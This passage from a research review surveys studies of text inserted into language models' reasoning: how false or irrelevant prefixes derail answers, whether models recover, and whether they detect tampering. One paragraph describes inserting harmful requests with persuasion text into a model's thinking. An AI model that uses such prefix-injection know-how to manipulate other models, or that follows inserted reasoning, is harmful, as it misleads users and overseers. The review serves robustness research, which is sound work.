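The models in these experiments read a finished solution that someone else had supplied, and most of them weren't reasoning models, so the results may not carry over directly to a prefix in the thinking block. But they suggest caution in interpreting prefix experiments. If the inserted text states a conclusion, a changed answer doesn't show that the model followed the argument for it. The list experiment has this limitation, since each inserted thought stated which item to omit.

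Early steps can matter a great deal when the solution doesn't state a final answer to copy. Garcia also used 60 artificial problems whose solutions work out the necessary quantities at the start and never restate the final answer. Errors in the first third of the solution lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3.3%, while errors in the last third lowered it only to 70%. A false value in a prefix could do similar damage if the rest of the solution depends on it.

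### Error type and task difficulty

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used a method closer to an inserted prefix. They took a correct solution the model had written, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They then counted how often the error led to a wrong final answer. They mainly tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 2024 non-reasoning model.

This happened more often on tasks that were harder for the model. The rate was 3.9% on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test covering many subjects), and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). Within MMLU, where the format is always the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

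The type of error also differed between these tasks. The errors inserted into GSM8K solutions were wrong numbers, while those in the other tasks were false statements in words. To separate the effects of difficulty and error type, Jia and Mu tried both types of error on both easy and hard arithmetic. Wrong numbers led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on the hard arithmetic task. For false statements, the rates were 6.5% and 18.6%. In an analysis of all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the analysis could explain, and error type for 0.8%.

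The second figure understates how much the type of error can matter. On hard arithmetic, a wrong number was more than three times as harmful as a false statement. But the size of the numerical error made little difference. Small and large changes gave rates within four points of each other on the same task.

This is probably because the model can solve an easy problem without the altered step, but has to rely on what is already written when the problem is hard. If so, an inserted prefix is most dangerous on problems near the limit of the model's ability, where users are also least likely to notice a wrong answer.

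Human raters checked a sample of the results and found the same trend, but smaller. The automatic scoring sometimes marked correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard as wrong. In a random sample from that benchmark, the raters judged that the error carried through in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under automatic scoring. They found rates of 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K.

Earlier errors did more harm than later ones. Across all the tasks, an error a quarter of the way through the reasoning led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for an error three-quarters of the way through. This is partly because more steps can build on an early error.

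Jia and Mu also tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Errors carried through less often than in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model of similar size (16.8% versus 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard, for example). However, the researchers altered steps in the solution that the model wrote after its thinking block, so the lower rate may not mean that reasoning models resist inserted errors well. If the original thinking was still in context, the model could use the correct reasoning there. It has no earlier reasoning to use when a prefix is inserted at the start of its thinking.

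For closed models, the evidence on error type is less direct. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partly finished solutions to GSM8K problems and compared their accuracy with and without five kinds of alteration, using 100 problems for each kind.

| Alteration | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A wrong result in an equation | 18.0 points |
| A change of units partway through | 8.6 points |
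| A false claim attributed to the problem's author | 2.8 points |
| Missing steps | 2.2 points |
| Irrelevant additions | 0.4 points |

A wrong result replaces a value that the model needs. The false claims did much less harm, perhaps because the correct equation remained beside them. In the published example of irrelevant additions, the text contained the final answer, so the model could have copied it, as in Garcia's experiments. The result for units is hard to interpret because the converted values were correct and many of the questions didn't specify a unit, so some answers counted as wrong may have given the correct quantity in a different unit.

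The average for wrong equations also combines very different results for small and large models. Accuracy fell from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B, from 98% to 73% for GPT-4o-mini and from 99% to 92% for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy. However, the partial solution was apparently part of the prompt, so the models could treat it as someone else's work. In one reply, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out a typo in the solution and recalculated the value. These results don't show whether the same models would correct an error in their own thinking block.

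The measured effect depends heavily on the set-up, even for the same model and benchmark. When Jia and Mu altered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own solutions to GSM8K problems, 12.4% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. When Aravindan and Kejriwal gave it partial solutions with wrong equations, its accuracy fell by 35 points. The studies differ in who wrote the solution, where it appeared and how the researchers chose the problems, and neither tested which of these differences mattered.

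## Recognising bad reasoning and recovering from it

A model that builds on a bad inserted thought may be unable to tell that the thought is bad, or it may be able to tell and continue anyway. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the same thoughts to test whether models could identify unhelpful ones and whether they could recover from them. Models first judged whether a thought was helpful, then solved the problem with that thought placed at the start of their own thinking.

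### Four kinds of unhelpful thought

The researchers paired four kinds of unhelpful thought with 2,064 questions from five benchmarks: AIME 2024 and MATH-500 for mathematics, ARC Challenge and GPQA Diamond for science, and HumanEval for programming. One question describes a polynomial p of degree 5 and asks for p(8).

| Kind of thought | Example for this question |
|---|---|
| Uninformative | Rambling about going step by step and having found the answer, with no mention of polynomials |
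| Irrelevant | A solution to a question about photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | A solution for p(6), where p has degree 3 |
| Incorrect | An attempt at the right question that arrives at 1/9 instead of 3/56 |

The researchers wrote the uninformative thoughts by hand and took the others from R1-Distill models, the family that includes R1-Qwen. The irrelevant thoughts were reasoning about other questions in the set. For the misdirecting thoughts, OpenAI's o4-mini changed each question slightly to give it a different answer, and R1-Distill models solved the new version. The incorrect thoughts came from the smallest and most error-prone R1-Distill model, which the researchers left out of the tests. It made suitable mistakes on only 1,240 of the questions.

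The researchers also cut the irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts to 10%, 33% and 66% of their original length. Full-length thoughts usually end with an answer, but those cut to 10% contain little more than the opening.

The tests covered three families of open-weight models from early 2025. The R1-Distill models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the s1.1 and EXAONE Deep models had 7 to 32 billion.

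### Judging a thought

The researchers tested recognition only in the R1-Distill models. They gave each model a problem, a thought and a yes-or-no question suited to that kind of thought. For irrelevant thoughts, the model had to decide whether the reasoning had solved the given problem or a different one. The models often started solving the problem themselves despite instructions not to, so the researchers prefilled the start of the models' thinking with a sentence about the judging task.

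Most of the models correctly identified uninformative, irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts as unhelpful. Larger models did better and identified irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly. Incorrect thoughts were much harder to identify. The models judged them less accurately than they solved the same questions from scratch, and they were better at accepting correct reasoning than at rejecting incorrect reasoning. They may tend to approve of any reasoning that is about the right question.

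The high scores probably overstate what a model would notice unprompted, because the yes-or-no question told it which fault to look for. The correct answer was also always "no". The researchers tested helpful reasoning separately, but only with the question they used for incorrect thoughts, so the results don't show how often a model would wrongly call relevant reasoning irrelevant.

Models' ability to find real mistakes varies widely by task and model. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) used a benchmark in which models must find the first wrong step in a piece of reasoning. R1-Qwen-32B found it 89.4% of the time in multistep arithmetic but only 31.4% of the time in logical deduction. OpenAI's o3 scored 91.0% in arithmetic and 82.7% in deduction.

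### Recovering from the same thought

For the recovery test, Yang and colleagues inserted the thought at the start of the thinking block and left the block open, so the model could object to the thought, start again or continue from it. Comparing the model's accuracy with and without the insertion shows how well it recovered.

Without an insertion, every R1-Distill model had an accuracy above 70%. All four kinds of inserted thought lowered accuracy, and irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts lowered it most. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy, a drop that would take a model from 75% to 6%.

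The gap between recognising bad reasoning and recovering from it is widest for irrelevant thoughts, which the larger models recognised almost perfectly when asked. For incorrect thoughts, poor recognition could explain much of the loss in performance.

The researchers read 30 failures of the 70B model after short irrelevant thoughts. In 28 of them, the model continued the inserted line of reasoning. In the other two, it returned to the right question but made a mistake. The model stopped to reconsider at least once in 29 of the 30 failures, but it only rechecked its work on the wrong problem. Phrases such as "wait" are therefore weak evidence that a model is checking its reasoning against the question.

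The researchers also read 30 successes. In 16, the model noticed during its thinking that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only in its final response. The remaining five were lucky guesses. A model can therefore recover from an inserted thought even when its thinking block shows no correction.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They inserted an arithmetic mistake at the start of the thinking of three R1-Distill models (8B, 14B and 32B) and Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K, the R1-Distill models corrected the mistake in their thinking less than 6% of the time, but in 55% to 78% of cases their final answer was correct even though their thinking had reached a wrong result. Qwen3-4B recovered in its thinking much more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and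 81.9% of MATH-500 cases. In another 20.1% and 10.8% of cases, respectively, it recovered only in the final answer.

Phan and colleagues attribute the late corrections to a hidden ability to detect errors. A simpler explanation is that the model solves the problem again when it writes the answer. They tested this by hiding the question, and late corrections still occurred. But reasoning usually restates the numbers in a problem, so the model may still have had enough information to recalculate.

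Models rarely recovered this way from their own mistakes. Without an insertion, R1-Distill's 8B model reached a wrong result in its thinking on 17.5% of GSM8K questions, and gave the right answer anyway on only 1.9%. The model presumably found these questions hard, whereas an inserted mistake can also appear in an easy question that the model can quickly solve again.

Recovery also becomes harder as a model gets further into a bad line of reasoning. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen3-4B's own failed attempts at 2026 AIME problems. The researchers cut each attempt at ten points and had the model continue 16 times from each. In the published examples, the model often succeeded from early cuts, but its success rate dropped sharply at later cuts and stayed low.

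*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a related gap in ordinary language models, which often failed to correct an error in their own output even when they could correct the same error in text attributed to someone else. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. An inserted prefix looks like the model's own output, which is where models more often leave errors uncorrected.

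### An instruction and a cue

Yang and colleagues tried two ways to help the models recover. One was a general warning in the user's message, which told the model that its earlier thoughts might contain mistakes and that it should find and correct them. The other was a corrective cue, "But wait, let me think again", at the end of the inserted thought.

The instruction changed accuracy by −0.05 to +0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it had almost no effect and sometimes did slight harm. The cue raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, and by 0.02 to 0.13 for the other kinds. Even for the two kinds it helped most, the cue brought the models back to at most about half their normal accuracy.

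The paper shows most accuracies only in charts, but these figures are enough to limit the recovery share for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts. If accuracy with the cue is at most half the normal accuracy, the share is at most 0.5, and it can reach 0.5 only if the insertion had reduced accuracy to zero. The share is at least 0.15, because the cue restored at least 0.15 and the loss can't be more than 1.

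The size of the loss matters for the instruction. Normal accuracy was above 0.7, and the cue failed to restore half of that, which is at least 0.35. The cue did restore at least 0.15, so the total loss was at least 0.5.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy | Approximate recovery share |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the user's message | −0.05 to +0.02 | −0.1 to 0.04 |
| Cue at the end of the inserted thought | +0.15 to +0.34 | 0.15 to 0.5 |

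This comparison doesn't show why the cue worked better, because the two remedies differ in both wording and position. The instruction came before the inserted thought, while the cue came right before the model continued. The cue was also in the first person, so the natural way to continue from it was to reconsider. The researchers didn't try the instruction inside the thinking block or the cue in the user's message.

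The cue may help with full-length thoughts partly because they end with an answer. Garcia found that models often follow a stated answer even when the steps before it contradict it. A model that reaches such an answer has little reason to keep thinking unless the cue prompts it to. But full-length irrelevant thoughts also end with an answer, and the cue helped much less with those. A model that reconsiders a photosynthesis question will probably produce another answer about photosynthesis, as in the 29 failures where the model rechecked the wrong problem.

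A cue such as "Wait" can help a model recover from irrelevant text more effectively when the model has already started on the right problem. When von Recum and colleagues inserted an unrelated thought a tenth of the way through a model's reasoning on logic problems, adding "Wait" raised their measure of recovery by 20.5 points on average.

### Whether larger models do worse

Larger models were better at recognising irrelevant thoughts but no better, and often worse, at recovering from short ones. When Yang and colleagues cut irrelevant thoughts to 10% of their length, the smallest R1-Distill model they tested was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Larger models did no better in the s1.1 and EXAONE Deep families either. The trend was weaker for longer irrelevant thoughts and disappeared at full length. Neither the instruction nor the cue removed the trend.

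The researchers then tested whether the trend extends to harmful requests. While a model worked on a harmless question, they inserted a harmful request into its thinking along with text meant to make it comply. The smallest model in each family gave the fewest harmful answers. When they put almost the same text in the user's message instead, the larger R1-Distill models resisted better than the smaller ones. Testing models with ordinary user messages can therefore be misleading about which model is safer against inserted reasoning.

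In the closest replication, described earlier, Li and Goyal inserted unrelated reasoning on problems that every model could reliably solve. The table shows how often models from two families recovered, depending on where the unrelated reasoning was inserted.

| Model | At the start | One-fifth of the way through | Four-fifths of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
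| Qwen3-8B | 71.0% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.5% | 74.5% | 82.5% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 44.0% | 66.0% | 62.0% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 48.5% | 77.0% | 80.5% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 21.0% | 70.5% | 88.5% |

At the start, the largest model did worst in both families. The pattern also holds across the whole experiment, where the five models with 32 billion parameters recovered 16.5% to 53.0% of the time and the nine with 8 billion or fewer recovered 44.0% to 97.0%. But recovery rates varied widely among models of the same size, so size isn't the only factor. Training also differs, even within a family. Qwen3-32B learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while the smaller Qwen3 models learned from larger ones.

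When the unrelated text came late, the largest R1-Qwen model recovered best, though the largest Qwen3 model still did worst. Larger models recovered less well when the text came at the start, but keeping the model's own first paragraph also weakened this trend. It raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 32.5% to 75.0%, a recovery share of 0.63, and narrowed the gap between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-32B from 64.5 percentage points to 25.

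The main evidence that models can nevertheless recover from bad reasoning comes from von Recum and colleagues. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models on problems that all nine could solve, and altered each model's own reasoning at five points with changes such as wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and unrelated thoughts. The models usually recovered, and larger ones generally did better. One test on logic problems added five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between one and the next. QwQ-32B still answered 99.1% of the problems correctly, compared with 45.6% for R1-Qwen-1.5B.

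Recovery lengthened the models' reasoning, by 53% to 665% after an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. Recovery also seemed to depend on doubt. When another model rewrote the reasoning so far in a more assertive style, the tested model expressed doubt in 7.6% of its next sentences, about half the normal rate. This change in style lowered accuracy more consistently than the inserted errors did.

These results are compatible with the failures at the start. The earliest alteration came a tenth of the way through, and most alterations affected only one step, so the model usually still had its own opening reasoning to return to. Von Recum and colleagues criticise Yang and colleagues' method as less realistic because it uses none of the model's own reasoning. That criticism is fair for disturbances partway through a task, such as a faulty tool result, but Yang and colleagues' method is the closer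 match for inserted prefixes, which also come before any of the model's own reasoning.

The effect of model size can also depend on the kind of error. Larger models lost less accuracy when Aravindan and Kejriwal gave them partial solutions with wrong equations, as described earlier. But in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) found larger models much more likely to follow a false step. Xin gave 25 open models a puzzle about letters in four boxes, in which they had to swap the contents of pairs of boxes and write down the new arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement with a false but possible one and had the model continue. The smallest Qwen3 models followed the false arrangement through to their answer 16% to 18% of the time, and the largest did so 97% to 100% of the time.

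The small models mostly made other mistakes instead of recovering, though, and no model returned to the correct arrangement more than 6% of the time. Xin's explanation for the difference from the equation study is that a wrong equation often conflicts with numbers in the question, so a capable model can recalculate, but to catch a false arrangement it would have to redo every earlier swap. None of the models could reliably track four or more swaps without writing them down.

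This explanation doesn't cover short irrelevant thoughts, which a model can easily check against the question. Perhaps larger models are better at continuing any text they are given, but none of these experiments tests that directly. In a related setting, *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports that with thinking turned off, larger Qwen3 models were worse than smaller ones at ignoring stray instructions in reference text. Turning thinking on made models of up to about 32 billion parameters even worse, but partly helped larger models with a different architecture.

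Several of these studies appeared in 2026, but their experiments on inserted reasoning used models from 2025 or earlier. Xin's models also either had thinking turned off or were not reasoning models. So it is still unknown whether the larger reasoning models of 2026 recover worse from short irrelevant thoughts. Researchers could test this by using the original method on current open-weight models.

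## Whether a model can tell that its reasoning was altered

Yang and colleagues found that telling models their earlier thoughts might contain mistakes barely helped. Developers can also warn a model that someone else may have altered its reasoning. To act on that warning, the model has to find the alteration or discount the whole passage, including any sound reasoning in it. The models that von Recum and colleagues tested usually recovered from altered steps, but this doesn't show that they detected the alterations.

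### Edits to the reasoning of open models

The most direct test is in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (June 2026), which covers four open-weight reasoning models: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The researchers collected reasoning on GPQA Diamond, the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They made six kinds of edit: inserting an irrelevant step, deleting one step, deleting the second half, paraphrasing one step, paraphrasing a long stretch, and substituting another model's reasoning about the same question. In the detection tests they edited a random half of the cases, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

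In the alerted condition, the prompt told the model that someone had access to its reasoning and might have modified it. Without this notice, in the unalerted condition, models detected changes no better than chance. They didn't comment on anything odd even when half of their reasoning was missing or another model had written all of it. The researchers ran their remaining tests with the alert.

The alert helped only modestly. When the models judged a complete piece of reasoning, accuracy was generally a little above 50%, and many results were within the range of chance. Most GPQA and MMLU-Pro results were within that range even when the second half of the reasoning had been deleted. The models did better on the irrelevant inserted step and on AIME. With 200 questions, a model that guesses will usually score between 43% and 57%, so these tests could miss a weak ability but not a strong one.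 With 30 AIME problems, the range is about 32% to 68%.

In another version of the test, the researchers supplied only the first half of the reasoning, and the model had to continue it, solve the problem and report any tampering. In one condition, another model had written that first half, which made it an inserted reasoning prefix in the full sense. Models were mostly no more accurate at reporting tampering than when they were given complete reasoning, and their accuracy was often below 50% for substituted or paraphrased text. The researchers suggest that models follow instructions less reliably while thinking than in their final answers. If so, models may sometimes have suspected tampering without reporting it.

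The researchers also tested whether models have a special sense of their own reasoning, which should make edits to it easier to detect. They repeated the test on complete reasoning with text from a different model, and told the tested model that another model had written it. None of the four models was significantly better at detecting edits to its own reasoning.

### Finding the edit

In a further test, the researchers edited every case, told the model what kind of edit they had made and asked where it was. On MMLU-Pro, the models' accuracy at locating an inserted irrelevant step ranged from 42.5% (gpt-oss-120b) to 89.5% (Qwen3-235B). For a deleted or paraphrased step, every model's accuracy was in the low single digits.

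The inserted step was always the same sentence about the Amazon rainforest, which is easy to spot in a geometry problem. When the researchers instead inserted a sentence that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the surrounding reasoning, detection accuracy fell well below 50% for all four models. A model that always answered that its reasoning was unaltered would score 50%, so the lower scores must also reflect false alarms or missing verdicts.

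In the published cases where models detected altered reasoning, they noticed inconsistencies within the text or between the text and the question. Kimi K2.5 found a deleted step because the reasoning went through the options of a multiple-choice question in order and skipped H. Qwen3-235B noticed that some substituted reasoning had mixed up the option labels. A reader who hadn't written the reasoning could make the same checks. A fluent, on-topic prefix with one false value would give a model much less to notice.

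In an informal Alignment Forum post, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar result with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MATH-500. According to the summary in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, the models rarely flagged edits, but did so more often when an edit contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

### Inserted preferences and Claude

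Claude models have done much better. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested eight models on harmless preferences, such as whether they prefer indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven rephrasings, which left 652 of 1,527 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted the start of a line of reasoning that favoured the option the model normally rejects, and let the model continue. Afterwards, they asked the model whether anyone had inserted part of its earlier output, and required it to answer immediately, without reasoning.

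They scored the verdicts by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of altered cases flagged + share of unaltered cases cleared) / 2

A model that always gives the same verdict has a balanced accuracy of 50%, whatever the mix of cases. Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% with no false alarms, which implies that it flagged about 35% of the altered cases. The open-model tests altered half of their cases, so their plain accuracy is roughly equivalent to balanced accuracy and can be compared with Opus 4.5's score.

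Accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers asked. In a separate comparison of questions, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy on inserted thinking was 72% with the usual question, 86% when the question explained how prefill works and listed signs to look for, and 96% when the model could reason before answering. Under the strongest questioning, it flagged 95% of the insertions. A plainer question that didn't mention tampering gave lower accuracy than the usual one.

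These figures need a large caveat because the inserted text wasn't in the models' real thinking. Closed models don't accept text in their actual thinking blocks, so the researchers turned reasoning off and opened an imitation thinking block in the visible reply. Opus 4.5 rarely writes a visible thinking tag in reply to a casual question. When it explained why it had flagged inserted thinking, it cited odd structure 97% of the time, mainly that tag.

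The tag may not fully explain why Opus flagged altered replies. It didn't flag unaltered ones, even though those in the published examples also contain a visible thinking block. Its explanations may also be wrong, as models' accounts of the missing list items often were. Still, the results don't show that Opus 4.5 would catch 95% of insertions in its genuine hidden reasoning.

With the usual question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of the thinking insertions, even more than Opus. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) flagged almost none.

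### A warning before the reply

In the main experiments, the model received no warning before it replied. In an additional test on Opus 4.5, Wang and colleagues used a system prompt to warn the model that some of its text might come from someone else. They instructed it not to let such text steer it, but to continue as normal if the text sounded like its own. They inserted text into the thinking, the opening of the answer or an earlier turn. Detection rose by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45 points, depending on the insertion point.

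Because of how the researchers chose the questions, Opus 4.5 would normally pick its preferred option nearly every time. With inserted thinking, it resisted 48.6% of the time, a loss of about 51 points. A gain of 17 to 45 points would recover roughly 0.3 to 0.9 of that loss, compared with almost none for the general instruction that Yang and colleagues tried.

The tasks are very different, though, because a model that discounts a bad start on a mathematics problem still has to solve the problem, whereas it can return to its usual preference for origami as soon as it discounts an inserted argument for knitting. The warning also did some harm. When nobody had tampered with the earlier turn, Opus departed from it 12% of the time with the warning and 1% of the time without it.

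### Why detection and resistance come apart

Across all models, places and directions of the inserted text, the correlation between balanced detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. Models that were good at detecting insertions were hardly more likely to resist them. For Opus 4.5 and inserted thinking, the published rates imply approximately this breakdown:

| | Resisted | Followed the inserted text |
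|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 24% | 11% |
| **Not flagged** | 25% | 40% |

Opus did not flag about half of the insertions it resisted. Resistance and detection still seem to be related in this set of replies, since Opus resisted roughly 70% of the insertions it flagged and just under 40% of the others. But Opus was asked about tampering after it had replied, so resistance may have led to detection. In 16% of its explanations for flagging inserted thinking, Opus cited a contradiction, such as thinking that favoured one option followed by an answer that chose the other.

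Detection depends heavily on the style of the inserted text. When the researchers had other models rephrase the text while keeping its arguments, the odds of detection (the ratio of flagged to unflagged cases) rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5, but the rephrasing had no consistent effect on resistance. When the inserted text imitated the target model's own writing more closely, detection fell from 34% to 6% for Opus and from 89% to 4% for Sonnet, while resistance fell by less.

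Some models missed even absurd differences in style. When the inserted text was in pirate dialect, Sonnet 4.5 flagged it in 99.7% of cases, while DeepSeek V3 flagged it in none of 2,076. These figures combine all three insertion positions. Such a strange style may also lead a model to role-play.

Resistance depends mainly on what the model would otherwise have answered. The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32.4 times as high when the inserted text argued against the model's preference as when it argued for it. This is partly built into the measure, because a model has little reason to resist an argument for its own preference. A better test used only text that opposed Opus's preference. Opus resisted more often when it had preferred an option more consistently without interference, but its detection rate stayed flat.

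The gap between resisting inserted thinking and detecting it was widest on questions about ethics and power-seeking. Opus 4.5 resisted the inserted thinking in 86.8% of these cases, but its balanced detection accuracy was only 52.7%. It objected to the text without recognizing that it had been inserted, and treated it as a leading question or as its own mistake. In one reply, it dismissed an inserted earlier answer as its own overthinking.

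### Recognition that the model doesn't report

A model's internal processing can differ between its own text and other text even if the model never mentions this. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this through entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum covers every possible token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and rises as the probabilities spread out. The researchers gave each of five chat models its own answers to 20 prompts and the other models' answers to the same prompts. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. This difference was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

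They also tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could report a prefill. For instance, they asked it to think of a food and started its answer with a few words about haggis. For five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model assigned a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 to the verdict that its answer's opening was prefilled.

The researchers then replaced the model's stored representation of the question with one from a question that asked about haggis directly. The probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. The model therefore seems to reach its verdict by comparing the topic that the question led it to plan with the topic of the answer. The replacement worked even when made after the model had finished its answer, which suggests that the model makes this comparison only when it has to give a verdict.

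This reported recognition uses a different mechanism from the change in entropy. When the researchers repeated the replacement using only the part that represents entropy and surprise (how unlikely a token was), the verdict didn't change. Using only the remaining part reproduced the full effect.

If reasoning models work similarly, this would help explain why unalerted models didn't mention missing or substituted reasoning. It would also fit the finding that models were no better at reporting edits to their own reasoning, since lower entropy on their own text doesn't necessarily affect what they report. A comparison of topics would also miss most paraphrases and subtle errors. But this is only a possible explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B is a 2024 chat model without a thinking block and the test used very simple questions.

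### Why the results differ

The two June 2026 studies disagree less than they seem to. The three open-weight models that Wang and colleagues tested also performed close to chance. The high scores came mostly from Claude models, which the other researchers couldn't test because they needed access to the thinking block. Claude may well be better at detecting altered reasoning, but its imitation thinking block also gave it a cue that real reasoning wouldn't.

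The tasks also differ. An argument for an option that a model consistently rejects conflicts with something stable in the model, whereas a paraphrased step in a chemistry problem does not. If the paraphrase is accurate, failing to notice it does no harm.

The chance to reason before giving a verdict doesn't explain the gap, because the open models had that chance when they judged complete reasoning and Claude's usual question didn't allow it. However, the open models didn't get a list of signs to look for, and such a list helped Opus 4.5 considerably.

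The studies agree more closely that models rarely mention alterations unless asked. Wang and colleagues also gave 14 models ordinary conversations in which one of the assistant's turns had been replaced. Several models could identify the replacements when asked, but when told only to continue, just Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on them, and rarely. Africa, Souly and colleagues had also found the ability inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous in *Prefill awareness*. Several researchers worked on both studies, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

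Some verdicts also depended little on who wrote the text. When Wang and colleagues showed Opus 4.6 records of coding work, it denied having written almost all of them, including most of its own successful ones. For other records, Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added to GPT-5.2's messages. Its verdicts changed when the researchers removed the tags.

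## Warnings that the earlier reasoning is wrong

Someone who already distrusts a piece of reasoning can leave out any mention of tampering and tell the model that the reasoning is wrong. The model then doesn't have to detect anything and only needs to ignore the text and solve the problem again. *Process or Result?* (2025) describes a test of this approach with increasingly strong warnings.

### A false result after correct steps

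The researchers started with calculations that a model could already do, either as bare arithmetic or within a word problem. They changed digits in the result of the model's correct reasoning but left the steps alone. Then they asked the question again with the altered text in the prompt, presented as "your previous thought". The false result contradicted the steps above it, so a model that followed the steps would still get the right answer.

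The mildest of the three remedies tried was to tell the model that the inserted thought may be wrong. The second was to tell it that the thought is wrong and should be ignored. The strongest kept the second warning and also forced the reply to open with a statement that the thought was wrong.

They scored the answers with a compromising rate:

r = D_T / (2 · D_T − D_CPT)

D_T is the number of digits the researchers changed, and D_CPT is the number of compromised digits in the model's answer. Suppose they changed one digit, so D_T is 1. If the model corrects it, D_CPT is 0 and r = 1/(2 − 0) = 0.5. If the model keeps the false digit, D_CPT is 1 and r = 1/(2 − 1) = 1. The scale is easy to misread because 0.5 means the model resisted completely.

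The table shows DeepSeek-R1's results on six word problems. The last column assumes that all six runs counted.

| Remedy | Average rate | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 6 |
| The thought may be wrong | 0.83 | 4 |
| The thought is wrong, so ignore it | 0.83 | 4 |
| The same warning plus a forced opening | 0.50 | 0 |

R1 normally scores six out of six on these problems. Warning it that the inserted thought might be wrong restored two correct answers, a recovery share of about 0.33, and warning it that the thought was definitely wrong also restored two. The forced opening restored all six.

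Two correct answers in six warned runs are weak evidence that a warning helps. If the warning had no effect and two of the twelve runs, six with it and six without, happened to be correct, both would be warned runs 23% of the time. The result for the forced opening is much harder to attribute to luck. If the opening had no effect and six of twelve runs happened to be correct, all six would be runs with the forced opening only about once in 900 times.

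These results may also come from fewer than six runs. On three of the six problems, R1 had a fault that the researchers call "thinking stopped", in which it reasoned at some length and then returned an empty answer. They traced this to R1's own earlier reasoning about the same question being in the prompt, not to the length of the text. It rarely happened with bare arithmetic. Without those three runs, the 0.83 would come from two false answers and one correct one, and the recovery share would still be a third.

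Other models didn't show the same benefit. Kimi k1.5 stayed at 1.00 despite the warnings. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.50, which is full resistance, without a warning and 0.75 with one. Perhaps the warning drew its attention to a false result it would otherwise have ignored, though the increase could easily be chance.

In multiplication, the forced opening made R1's score worse. In the published failures, R1 dropped the false result, multiplied again and made a new mistake. The researchers scored these failures as 2, twice the score for adopting a false digit, so a high rate here doesn't show that R1 followed the altered text. The forced opening still had a drawback, because the steps in the returned thought were correct, and a model that ignores the whole thought loses them along with the false result.

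R1 accepted the false result, which fits Garcia's finding that a stated answer can outweigh the steps before it. That finding also held on 150 commonsense questions, where a model followed a wrong stated answer 76% of the time.

The evidence on warnings, though, comes from a few answers that the researchers checked by hand, and from models released in early 2025. The altered text was also in the prompt rather than in the thinking block. Yang and colleagues ran the closest test for text inside the thinking block. A general instruction to find mistakes produced almost no recovery, while a short "wait" cue did better.

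### Wrong drafts labelled as wrong

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, ran a much larger test with whole solutions. They gave reasoning models a problem together with a draft that had reached a wrong answer. The three strongest open-weight models on each task wrote the drafts, which included the written solution but not the thinking. The researchers used only problems that those three models sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong, and collected 16 answers per problem.

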